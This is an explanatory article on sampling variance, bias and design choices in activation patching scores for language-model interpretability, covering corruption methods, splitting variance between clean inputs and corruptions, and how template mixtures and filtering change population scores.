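# Sampling variance and estimation error in activation patching scores

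## What an activation patching score is and why it varies

Activation patching tests whether an internal part of a neural network matters for a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the part's output with the value it takes on a different input, and measures how much the network's final answer changes. A large change is evidence that the part matters. Researchers use the technique mostly on language models, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained model's internal parts produce its behaviour. It is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or resample ablation.

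The experiment produces a number called the patching score, which depends on the two inputs. Researchers therefore usually average the score over a dataset, but an average over a finite dataset has sampling error. The size of that error limits what anyone can conclude from a ranking of a model's parts, or from a claim that a few parts account for most of the behavior being studied.

### One patch, step by step

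A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. The output of any of these parts on a given input is its activation. A component is any part that one can patch: a head, a single neuron, the output of a whole layer, or an edge, which is the connection between two parts. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of this research still uses because it is small and well studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

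The standard test case is indirect object identification, a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used to work out which heads of GPT-2 small together complete a sentence with the right name. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Jessica". This is the clean input, the prompt on which the model shows the behaviour. The corrupted input replaces the second "Michael" with "Ashley", so no name occurs twice and nothing in the sentence singles out Jessica. The two inputs make a pair.

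The experiment also needs a metric, a number computed from the model's output. The model computes a raw score called a logit for every possible next token, and the usual metric for this task is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Jessica" minus the logit of "Michael". Patching one head then takes three runs.

1. Run the model on the corrupted input (Ashley) and store the head's activation.
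2. Run the model on the clean input (Michael) and record the logit difference. Say it is 3.5.
3. Run the clean input again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one and let all later layers recompute. Say the logit difference is now 2.9.

The patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names by 0.6, which is the head's patching score on this pair. The figures are invented, but the scale is realistic. Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name.

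*PatchLens* (2026) describes the same procedure as two prompts and three forward passes (a forward pass is one run from input to output) and adds that in research the experiment sweeps over layers, positions and prompt pairs. The choice of prompt pair determines which components patching can find. Patching a head that detects a repeated name can change the answer, because the head behaves differently on the two prompts. A head that only detects that the text is English behaves the same way on both, so its score will be close to zero even if the model relies on it heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a pair about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, where patching can locate the components that deal with the difference between the two leaders but not those that would treat any political leader alike.

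### The score as a causal effect

Write $e$ for the component, $x$ for the clean input and $x_{corr}$ for the corrupted one. Let $M_e(x)$ be the activation of $e$ on input $x$, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the metric when the model reads $x$ with component $e$ fixed at the value $m$. The patching score is

$$S(e, x, x_{corr}) = Y(x, M_e(x)) - Y(x, M_e(x_{corr}))$$

The first term is the clean run, since fixing a component at the value it would take anyway changes nothing. The second is the patched run. A positive score means the patch lowered the metric, so on this pair the component supports the behaviour. Scores can also be negative. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of −1.25 for a head in GPT-2 small that pushes the output towards the wrong name.

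The sign convention for scores varies between papers. Kramár and colleagues subtract the clean run from the patched run, as do Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. From here on, every score is clean minus patched, with the sign reversed for numbers from papers that use the other convention.

The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, the study of how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl used the example of a drug that gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin that may also affect the disease. To isolate the drug's effect through aspirin, a researcher would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken under treatment. Pearl called the resulting change the natural indirect effect. In a patching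 experiment, the text corresponds to the drug and the component to the aspirin. The experimenter leaves the text unchanged and makes only the component behave as if the text had changed.

With patients this is mostly a thought experiment, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the method to language models and noted that researchers can rerun the same sentence there under any intervention. They studied prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by that of "she". In their example, replacing "nurse" with "man" raised this ratio from 0.14 to 13.1. A neuron's indirect effect is the change in this ratio when the text still reads "nurse" and only that neuron takes the value it would have had with "man".

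The term "natural indirect effect" can cause confusion because its sign depends on the convention. With the clean input as the reference condition, Pearl's formula gives the score above with its sign flipped. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention, in which the term means clean minus patched.

The procedure described so far is called noising. The model runs on the clean input and one component receives its corrupted activation, which tests whether the component is necessary. In denoising, the model runs on the corrupted input and one component receives its clean activation, which tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a later component that works only if components A and B are both intact. Noising either A or B breaks it, so noising finds both. Denoising only one of them restores nothing, because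 the other is still corrupted. If the later component needs only one of A and B, denoising finds both and noising misses both.

The gap between noising and denoising scores can be large. For head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, which copies the right name to the output, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found an average effect of +0.294 by noising and +2.575 by denoising, on the same 1,000 pairs. The difference, −2.281, is an interaction, meaning that the head contributes less when the rest of the model also runs on the clean sentence. Testing more pairs would not close the gap, because the two methods measure different effects. From here on, "patching score" means the noising score, which is more commonly used to rank components.

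### Exact for one pair, random over many

For a fixed pair, the model's weights do not change between the three runs and the runs involve no chance, so repeating the experiment gives 0.6 again, apart from rounding in the hardware. The claim "on this sentence, with this replacement, the head contributes 0.6" therefore has no sampling error.

Researchers almost always want to make a claim about a whole class of sentences, such as that a head helps to identify indirect objects. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with slots for random names, places and objects, and made the corrupted versions by substituting three unrelated random names. The same head gets a different score on another pair from that generator. The experiment is still deterministic for a given pair, so the score varies only because the pair is drawn at random. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a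 component's importance is a random variable, not a fixed property. In their exact measurements on GPT-2 small, a typical edge's score varied from pair to pair by about half of its mean.

The quantity that such a claim is about is the population score, the expected patching score over the distribution $D$ of pairs that one wants to draw conclusions about:

$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,x_{corr}) \sim D}\,[\,S(e, x, x_{corr})\,]$$

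One estimates it with the sample mean, the average score over the $n$ pairs in the dataset:

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, x_{corr,i})$$

If the pairs are random draws from $D$ and every score is exact, this estimate is right on average, though the estimate from any one dataset will be too high or too low. There is no sampling error when every pair in the population is measured. For example, Kramár and colleagues built a small version of the task with six names, which allows only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. Measuring all 120 gives the exact population score for those six names, but not for a larger set of names. They also treat a single pair as a distribution with all its weight on one point, so every score has a population, even if that population has only one member.

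Scores vary between pairs because a head can matter more in one sentence than in another, not because of measurement noise. Averaging hides this variation. A head that scores 0.5 on every pair has the same population score as a head that scores 1 on half the pairs and 0 on the rest, but a researcher would probably want to describe them differently.

### Spread, standard error, coefficient of variation and bias

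Suppose a head scores 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 on five pairs. Its mean score is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

- Spread is the standard deviation of the score from pair to pair. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.30, so the spread is √(0.30 / 4) ≈ 0.27.
- Standard error is the standard deviation that the average itself would show if one drew new sets of five pairs again and again. For independent pairs it is the spread divided by the square root of their number: 0.27 / √5 ≈ 0.12.
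- Coefficient of variation is the spread divided by the absolute value of the mean: 0.27 / 0.5 ≈ 0.55.
- Bias is the part of the error that stays however many pairs one uses. If a shortcut method adds 0.1 to every score, the average comes out at 0.6 in place of 0.5, and the bias is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.

Using more pairs reduces the standard error but not the spread. With 500 pairs instead of five, the head's scores would still vary by about 0.27 from sentence to sentence, but the standard error of the average would fall to 0.27 / √500 ≈ 0.012. Because the standard error falls with the square root of the number of pairs, using a hundred times as many pairs reduces it only tenfold. Small samples remain common. For example, *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) patches every head and MLP layer in two models and averages over 10 pairs of tools. If each pair of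 tools supplies one independent score, the standard error is about a third of the spread.

The coefficient of variation puts the variability of components with different mean scores on a common scale, but it can become misleadingly large when the mean is near zero. A head with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.27 has a coefficient of 27, mostly because the mean is so small.

The typical total error of a patching score is the square root of the sum of its squared bias and squared standard error. With a bias of 0.1 and a standard error of 0.12, it is √(0.1² + 0.12²) ≈ 0.16. With 500 pairs it is still about 0.10, nearly all of it bias, so adding more pairs would barely reduce it.

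### Where the error comes from

An average patching score can differ from the population score because it depends on which clean inputs are in the dataset. A sample with too many sentences where the head has a large effect will overstate the population score.

Scores also vary with the choice of corrupted input. For the sentence about Michael and Jessica, using a name other than "Ashley" would have given the head a somewhat different activation and hence a different score. A dataset with only one corrupted input per clean input mixes this variation inseparably with the variation between clean inputs.

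Gradient approximations are a third source. Exact patching needs a separate run for each component on each pair, and a model can have a huge number of components. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. Many researchers therefore use attribution patching, which estimates all the scores at once from the slope of the metric. This estimate is accurate for small changes but often poor for large ones. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that on GPT-2 the resulting errors are consistently biased away from zero, so a larger dataset will not average them out.

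After averaging, researchers usually keep the components with the highest estimates and call the result a circuit. This selection can exaggerate effects, because an estimate can be among the highest partly through luck. For example, if 144 heads each have a population score of zero and a standard error of 0.12, and the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest-scoring head will typically score about 0.3. A reader who sees only that head will take it for a real effect.

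These errors are all relative to one fixed population score. A different distribution of pairs has its own population score, so scores can differ between distributions without any estimation error. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that one head in layer 5 of GPT-2 small ranks second among all 144 heads when the corrupted sentence contains three unrelated names, but falls outside the top 26 when the corruption only swaps the two names already present.

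Attempts to reduce variance can unintentionally change what the average score measures. To reduce variance, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) restricts its patching analysis to examples that share a single template and on which the clean and corrupted runs clearly favor opposite tokens. The scores probably vary less within that group, but their average describes only examples of that kind. The smaller standard error does not show whether the average holds for citations in general.

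The score also depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, patched the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and found that the last token of the subject looked more important when they measured probability than when they measured logit difference. Taking absolute values before averaging can also change the result. Two pairs with scores of +1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1.

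Two published scores for the same component can disagree because of error or because the studies measured different things. The disagreement is due to error if repeating both studies with exact patching and unlimited prompt pairs would eliminate it.

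## Choosing the corrupted inputs

The corrupted input affects a patching score only through the activation it supplies. Researchers can produce that activation in several ways, some of which need no second prompt. The choice of method changes the population score because it determines what information the component loses in the patch. It also changes the variance because some methods allow many replacements for the same clean sentence and others allow only one.

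### Ways to make the replacement activation

The two sentences in a minimal pair differ by one word. In the sentence about Michael and Jessica, replacing the second "Michael" with "Jessica" makes "Michael" the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda write that this edit traces the value and position of the indirect object, that an edit leaving no name repeated traces the model's detection of repetition, and that changing all the names should reach every relevant component. They recommend narrow edits for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a proposed circuit.

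Using a random other prompt as the corrupted input changes much more. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines resample ablation as patching from a second input drawn independently of the first. The two inputs can differ in anything that varies across the dataset, and they can agree by chance on the property under study.

Corrupting a prompt with Gaussian noise removes the need to write a second prompt. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the subject's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings. They ran each of 1,000 prompts with ten different noise draws, and the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%. *Mass-Editing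 Memory in a Transformer* (2022) also used ten draws, on 501 statements.

The other two common methods insert a constant. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference dataset, computed separately at each token position or pooled over all positions. Zero ablation uses zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

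An invented head shows how these methods change the mean and variance of the score. The task is to pick a verb that agrees with its subject, and half the sentences have a singular subject. The head outputs 4 on singular sentences and 2 on plural ones. Each unit of output adds 0.5 to the logit of the singular verb, and the metric is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. For the noise row, we assume that the noise removes all information about whether the subject is singular or plural, and gives the head's output a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.

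| Replacement | Output inserted | Score, singular sentence | Score, plural sentence | Mean score | Variance between sentences | Variance within a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal pair with the number flipped | 2 for singular, 4 for plural | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random other sentence | 2 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian noise | 3 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
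| Dataset mean | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.25 | 0 |

Patching from a random sentence halves the mean score because half of all random sentences have the same grammatical number as the clean one, and patching from those changes nothing. Zero ablation gives the same mean as three of the other methods, but its scores vary widely because it removes the head's constant output as well as the information about number.

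Patching in the dataset mean gives a score with no variance here, but the score matches the average over random sentences only because the metric is linear in the head's output. The head never outputs the mean value, 3, on a real sentence. If a later layer reacts to 3 in some special way, mean ablation will measure a reaction that patching from real sentences never triggers.

### What comparisons of corruption methods have found

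In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda used denoising to compare Gaussian noise with token replacement.

For factual recall, they built 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and restored five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at a time. The peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, while the peak with token replacement hardly stood out. Meng and colleagues had located factual recall in the middle layers based on the kind of peak that noise gave. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave more concentrated effects than noise.

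For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, they averaged over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean effect. With probability as the metric, they detected one of the three Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, using token replacement and none using noise. Using noise, they detected a head for repeated names that they missed with token replacement. Noise also gave head 10 in layer 0 a negative effect, although earlier work had found that this head helps with the task.

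A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a difference in detections, so the counts alone are weak evidence that noise disturbs the model. The attention measurements are stronger evidence. On clean prompts, the Name Movers' average attention to the right name was 0.58. Token replacement preserved this pattern with the two names exchanged, but with noise the attention was split between the names, 0.26 to one and 0.21 to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally steer the Name Movers, the logit difference returned to 1.04 of its clean value after token replacement but only 0.49 after noise. They concluded that noise probably pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, and recommended token replacement wherever a suitable substitute word exists.

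The choice of which word to corrupt also mattered. The experiments above changed the second mention of the subject's name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first two names instead, almost all their methods detected all three Name Movers.

Some ranking methods are much less sensitive to the choice of replacement than others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small using constant replacements (zero and mean) as well as resampled and Gaussian ones. The quality of the ordinary ranking, which patches one head at a time, ranged from 0.603 to 0.753 across the four. The paper's own method, which also measures each head's effect while other parts of the model are ablated, scored between 0.941 and 0.974.

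A statistically significant result can also depend on the choice of replacement. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether a circuit works better on the band of inputs used to extract it. With resampled activations, it worked slightly better in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model, and with zero ablation it disappeared, reversing in two models. The paper attributes the advantage to the resampled activations. A significance test could not have revealed this, because it measures only the variation within one choice of replacement.

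How much damage a replacement does depends on how much it changes. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) patched a transformer that writes mathematical formulas and measured how often "sin" was still among its three most likely symbols. It never was when every component was set to its dataset mean. It was 24% of the time when the replacement was an average over many corrupted formulas, and 70% of the time when the only change was from "sin" to "cos", presumably because the model does mostly the same computation for both functions.

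### Splitting the variance

Suppose that a researcher draws a clean input $x$ and then a corrupted input for it. The score $S$ varies for two reasons, and a short derivation separates them. Let $\mu$ be the population score and $E[S \mid x]$ the average score of clean input $x$ over all its possible corruptions. Then

$$S - \mu = \big(E[S \mid x] - \mu\big) + \big(S - E[S \mid x]\big)$$

The first bracket depends only on the clean input. The second is the luck of the particular corruption, and for every $x$ it averages to zero. The product of the two brackets therefore also averages to zero, so squaring both sides and taking the expectation leaves

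$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \mathrm{Var}_x\big(E[S \mid x]\big) + E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(S \mid x)\big]$$

The first term, $B$, is the between-input variance, and the second, $W$, is the within-input variance. The last two columns of the table above are $B$ and $W$ for the invented head. $W$ is zero whenever the clean input fully determines the replacement, as with zero ablation, a fixed dataset mean, or a rule such as "replace the second name with the other name in the sentence".

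Benchmarks often fix the replacement for each prompt. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, assigns every prompt a fixed counterfactual on the grounds that the counterfactual largely defines the task. This lets research groups compare results, but it restricts the population score to that one assignment. A zero $W$ therefore doesn't show how the scores would change with a different set of corrupted prompts.

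Estimating $B$ and $W$ separately requires at least two corruptions per clean input. Suppose three clean inputs have the scores (0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.9). The variances within the pairs are 0.02, 0.08 and 0.02, and their average, 0.04, is the estimate of $W$. The pair means are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a variance of 0.09. Part of that variance comes from the corruptions, because each mean averages only two of them. Subtracting $W/2 = 0.02$ leaves an estimate of 0.07 for $B$. Three inputs are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same calculation applies to a pilot run of any size.

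### More clean inputs or more corruptions

Now let a researcher draw $n$ clean inputs and $m$ independent corruptions for each. The average score contains $n$ independent draws of the between-input part and $nm$ independent draws of the within-input part, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

Adding corruptions reduces only the second term, while adding clean inputs reduces both. For example, suppose $B = 0.12$, $W = 0.06$ and the budget is 100 patched runs per component.

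- With 100 clean inputs and one corruption each, the variance is 0.12/100 + 0.06/100 = 0.0018, and the standard error is 0.042.
- With 20 clean inputs and five corruptions each, the variance is 0.12/20 + 0.06/100 = 0.0066, and the standard error is 0.081.

The second design has almost twice the error for the same number of patched runs. It uses fewer clean runs, but these are a tiny part of the compute in a sweep over 144 heads. Matching the first design's error while using five corruptions per input would require about 73 clean inputs and 367 patched runs.

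Extra corruptions do help when clean inputs are scarce, for example because someone has to write each one by hand. With only 20 clean inputs, going from one corruption to five lowers the variance from 0.009 to 0.0066, and the standard error from 0.095 to 0.081. Adding more corruptions cannot lower the variance below $B/20 = 0.006$, a standard error of 0.077, so five give most of the possible reduction.

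The 20-by-5 design also makes it easy to understate the error. If a researcher treats the 100 scores as independent, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.042, half the true value. Averaging the five scores for each clean input and computing the standard error from the 20 averages avoids this. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) averages scores this way in a study of a phrase that makes a model switch to French, with 100 prompts and five noise draws for each.

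Meng and colleagues used ten draws per prompt, which looks like more than needed by this standard. If their scores had the same ratio of $B$ to $W$ as the example, ten draws on each of 1,000 prompts would take ten times as many runs as one draw and lower the standard error by only about a sixth. Noise may well have a higher $W$ than in the example, in which case the extra draws would lower the error more. Extra draws can also make normalized scores more stable. Many denoising studies divide each restored effect by the gap between the clean and the corrupted run, and this ratio can be erratic when the gap comes from a single noise draw.

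*Where's the Plan?* (2026) shows that estimates can remain imprecise with few prompts. The study used five prompt pairs, with 20 samples from each, to look for signs that models plan rhymes ahead. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the largest effect was 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72. The paper computed this interval by resampling whole pairs, so it did not treat the 100 samples as independent.

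### One corrupted prompt for every clean input

The nested formula assumes fresh corruptions for each clean input. Storing one corrupted prompt's activations and patching them into every clean run saves work, but if the aim is a claim about corrupted prompts in general, it leaves an error that more clean inputs cannot remove.

Some corrupted prompts reduce the metric more than others on nearly every clean sentence. Let $C$ be the variance that comes from this overall strength of a corrupted prompt, and let $R$ be the rest of the within-input variance, so that $W = C + R$ when clean and corrupted prompts are independent draws. With fresh corruptions, strong and weak ones average out. With one reused prompt, every score contains the same deviation, and the variance of the average becomes

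$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{B}{n} + C + \frac{R}{n}$$

Suppose that $C = 0.02$ and $R = 0.04$ in the example above. With 100 clean inputs, the variance is 0.0012 + 0.02 + 0.0004 = 0.0216, so the standard error is 0.147 instead of 0.042. With a million clean inputs, the standard error would still be 0.141.

The deviation cannot be detected from the scores, because it is the same in all 100 of them and does not add to the variation between them. The usual formula therefore gives a standard error of about 0.040. Using several corrupted prompts solves most of the problem. With ten of them, each paired with ten clean inputs, the shared term falls to $C/10$ and the standard error to 0.060.

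The same problem can arise without anyone choosing a single prompt. Fixing the random seed can apply one noise vector to the whole dataset. For its resampled and Gaussian replacements, *Conditional Co-Ablation* draws one activation per head before scoring and then keeps it. This makes sense because the method compares two states of the model, and a fresh draw for each state would add noise to the comparison. But averaging over more prompts does not remove that draw's effect on the head's score. A dataset mean also contains a shared error because it is estimated from a finite sample. That error shrinks as the reference set grows, so it is less serious than the error from a single reused prompt.

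If the claim is only about the chosen prompt, the researcher is estimating a different population score, and $C$ is no longer an error.

### The strength of the noise

Researchers who corrupt inputs with Gaussian noise have to choose its amplitude. Meng and colleagues reported that when they reduced the noise from three standard deviations of the embeddings to one, the total effect became very small, so the contributions of individual components were hard to see.

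For weak noise there is a mathematical reason for this. Let the noise be $a\varepsilon$, where $a$ is the amplitude and $\varepsilon$ a standard Gaussian vector. If the network responds smoothly, the score for a given clean input is approximately

$$S \approx -a\, g^{\top}\varepsilon + a^2 q(\varepsilon)$$

where $g$ is the slope of the metric with respect to the noise, acting through the patched component, and $q$ collects the curvature. The values $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally likely, so the first term averages to zero. The mean score therefore grows with $a^2$, while its standard deviation over noise draws grows with $a$. Halving the amplitude cuts the mean to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half. The coefficient of variation doubles, and it takes four times as many draws to reach the same relative precision.

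Strong noise has a different effect. The earlier comparison of noising and denoising on the same head showed a large interaction between the head and the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on this interaction:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, K$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change the corruption causes in the component's output, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $K$ is the largest curvature of the metric between the runs. A stronger corruption makes both changes larger, so the score can include more interaction. The rankings of heads in GPT-2 small fit this account. Noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically when the corruption changes one word from singular to plural (a rank correlation of 0.996) and very similarly when it swaps the two names (0.919). With three random names, the correlation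 is 0.509.

Méloux and colleagues measured how noise strength affects the selected circuit in GPT-2 small. They tested amplitudes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The coefficient of variation of this index peaked at an amplitude near 0.2.

They offer the result as evidence of instability, but they also write that changing the amplitude changes the experimental question. Different circuits at amplitudes of 0.05 and 2 could both be right, because a component that carries the effect of a small disturbance need not carry the effect of a large one. Different circuits from repeated runs at the same amplitude would be better evidence of instability, because only the sample changes between those runs.

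The peak near 0.2 is a measurement of the second kind, because the variation in the index is calculated separately at each amplitude. It therefore suggests instability at that noise level, though a changing question could be the cause. Suppose that weak noise reliably produces one circuit, strong noise produces another that shares no edges with it, and at some amplitude in between, half the runs produce each. Ten runs then form 45 pairs, of which 20 overlap fully and 25 don't overlap at all. The coefficient of variation is about 1.1, compared with zero at either extreme. Nobody has shown that this happens in GPT-2 small, and the circuits in the sweep came from gradient approximations, which add their own errors.

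More clean inputs and noise draws would separate the two explanations, since they would shrink the sampling error at each amplitude but not a real difference between amplitudes. Until someone runs that test, a circuit found with noise is evidence only about the amplitude and model used. The amplitude is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the model's embeddings. Meng and colleagues used noise of 0.025 on GPT-J to match its embeddings, so an amplitude of 0.2 on that model would be eight times their setting.

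## Choosing the clean inputs

The claim that a head helps to identify indirect objects does not specify which sentences it covers, so in practice the dataset determines this. An average score is an estimate for sentences like those in the dataset, in the same proportions.

### What goes into the population

Besides the task itself, a researcher chooses the templates, the words or numbers that fill their slots, and whether to keep prompts that the model gets wrong. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a task as a probability distribution over inputs and their correct outputs. A subtask is the same distribution limited to some of the inputs, such as those from one template. Since Sun defines an edge's importance as an expectation over the task, the population score is a weighted average of the subtask scores:

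$$\mu = \sum_t w_t\, \mu_t$$

Here $w_t$ is the share of inputs that belong to subtask $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the component's population score on that subtask.

Seemingly harmless choices about how to generate inputs can change each type's share of the dataset. Sun studied how gemma-2-2b adds two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. Suppose a generator draws both numbers uniformly from 0 to 99,999,999. Since 90% of those numbers have eight digits, about 81% of the sums will add two eight-digit numbers. If the generator instead picks each number's length first, with all eight lengths equally likely, that share falls to about 1.6%. A paper could describe either dataset as "addition with up to eight digits", but results from the first would mostly reflect sums of two eight-digit numbers.

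The choice of slot words can matter less. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a task in which the model copies a word from an earlier sequence, and varied only how common the words were in the training data. In the largest model, the mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.385 when the two word samples were similarly common and 0.366 when they came from different frequency bands. The difference is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero.

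### Dropping the prompts the model gets wrong

Many researchers keep only prompts that the model answers correctly. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, did so when they traced how models identify indirect objects. This makes sense if the question is how the model finds the right name, but it changes the population. Let $p$ be the share of prompts the model gets right, and let $\mu_R$ and $\mu_W$ be a component's mean scores on the right and wrong ones. Then

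$$\mu = p\,\mu_R + (1-p)\,\mu_W \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_R - \mu = (1-p)(\mu_R - \mu_W)$$

Suppose the model answers 75% of prompts correctly, and a head's average score is 0.8 on those prompts and 0.2 on the rest. Its population score is 0.65 over all prompts and 0.8 over only the prompts the model answers correctly. More data will not close this gap of 0.15. Excluding the prompts the model gets wrong therefore biases the estimate if the claim is about all prompts, but not if the claim is only about prompts the model answers correctly.

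Dropping the prompts that the model gets wrong can also hide the components that cause the errors. A head that pushes towards the wrong name might score −0.2 when the model is right and −1.0 when it fails. The head's population score is then −0.4 over all prompts, but −0.2 after the researcher removes the failures.

Filtering can also change the mix of prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the smallest model, Pythia-70m, copied correctly 30.1% of the time in the rarest of the four main frequency bands and 67.0% in the most common. If a dataset had equal numbers of prompts from these two bands, 69% of those left after filtering would have common words. Filtering with a more accurate model would leave a more even mix, so the two models' average scores would be partly based on different prompts. Using only the prompts that both models get right would put them on the same set, though a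 narrower one.

The effect is small when the model is nearly always right. At 98% accuracy, the head in the first example would gain only 0.012 from filtering. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) used each model only on tasks where it was reasonably accurate, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

### Mixtures of templates

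Scores can vary widely across a dataset with several templates even when every prompt from the same template gives the same score. Suppose a component scores 1 on every prompt from template A and 0 on every prompt from template B, and each template supplies half the prompts. The mean is 0.5 and every score lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the coefficient of variation is 1.

As with clean inputs and their corruptions, the variance splits into two parts, here one within templates and one between them:

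$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_t w_t\,\sigma_t^2 + \sum_t w_t\,(\mu_t - \mu)^2$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the spread within template $t$. In the table below, $\sigma_t$ is zero throughout, so all the spread comes from differences between templates.

| Score in A | Score in B | Share of A | Mean | Spread | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
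| 1.0 | 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 1.0 | −1.0 | 50% | 0 | 1.0 | undefined |

The component with scores of opposite sign affects the metric on every prompt, but those scores cancel in the average, so it ranks alongside components that have no effect. A component that matters only in a rare template also ranks low, because its score of 1.0 on that template becomes 0.1 when averaged over all prompts.

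The sign of an effect can reverse between prompts in a real model. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, describe a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt, but patching it on another prompt favoured singular verbs.

Splitting the scores by template quickly shows whether a high coefficient of variation comes from mixing templates. If the scores vary much less within each template than they do overall, the component behaves differently in different templates, and adding prompts from the same mixture will only estimate its average more precisely.

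### Experiments on templates

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why Méloux and colleagues had found different circuits after paraphrasing their prompts. For each of three tasks, they took 1,000 prompts written in different templates and scored every edge separately for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The tasks were subject-verb agreement, indirect object identification, and "greater-than", where the model completes a range of years with a later year. The scores were gradient approximations, so approximation error could account for some of the differences between prompts.

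They compared the prompts in two ways. They ranked each prompt's edges by absolute score and projected the rankings onto a two-dimensional map, where prompts with similar rankings lie close together. They also selected a circuit with the same number of edges for each prompt and computed the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits. They chose this number so that the circuits reproduced the model's behaviour with an average error below 20%.

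For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. This overlap is better evidence for the grouping than the projection map, because such projections can exaggerate gaps between clusters. The overlap within groups also shows that the circuits were not simply too noisy to match.

The templates in this example differ in the position of the changed noun as well as in wording. In "The [noun] from the [nouns]", the corrupted prompt changes the number of the first noun, and the model has to carry that information forward to predict the verb. In "The [nouns] said the [noun]", the changed noun is the last word, so the information is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. This difference alone could produce two groups of circuits. The groups would then reflect a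 real difference in what the model has to do, but a paraphrase that kept the changed word in the same position might have a much smaller effect.

Wu and colleagues report that the circuits depend on the template in all three tasks. The evidence is weakest for the greater-than task because their appendix lists only one sentence pattern for it, so results from that task can show at most that the words and years in the slots matter.

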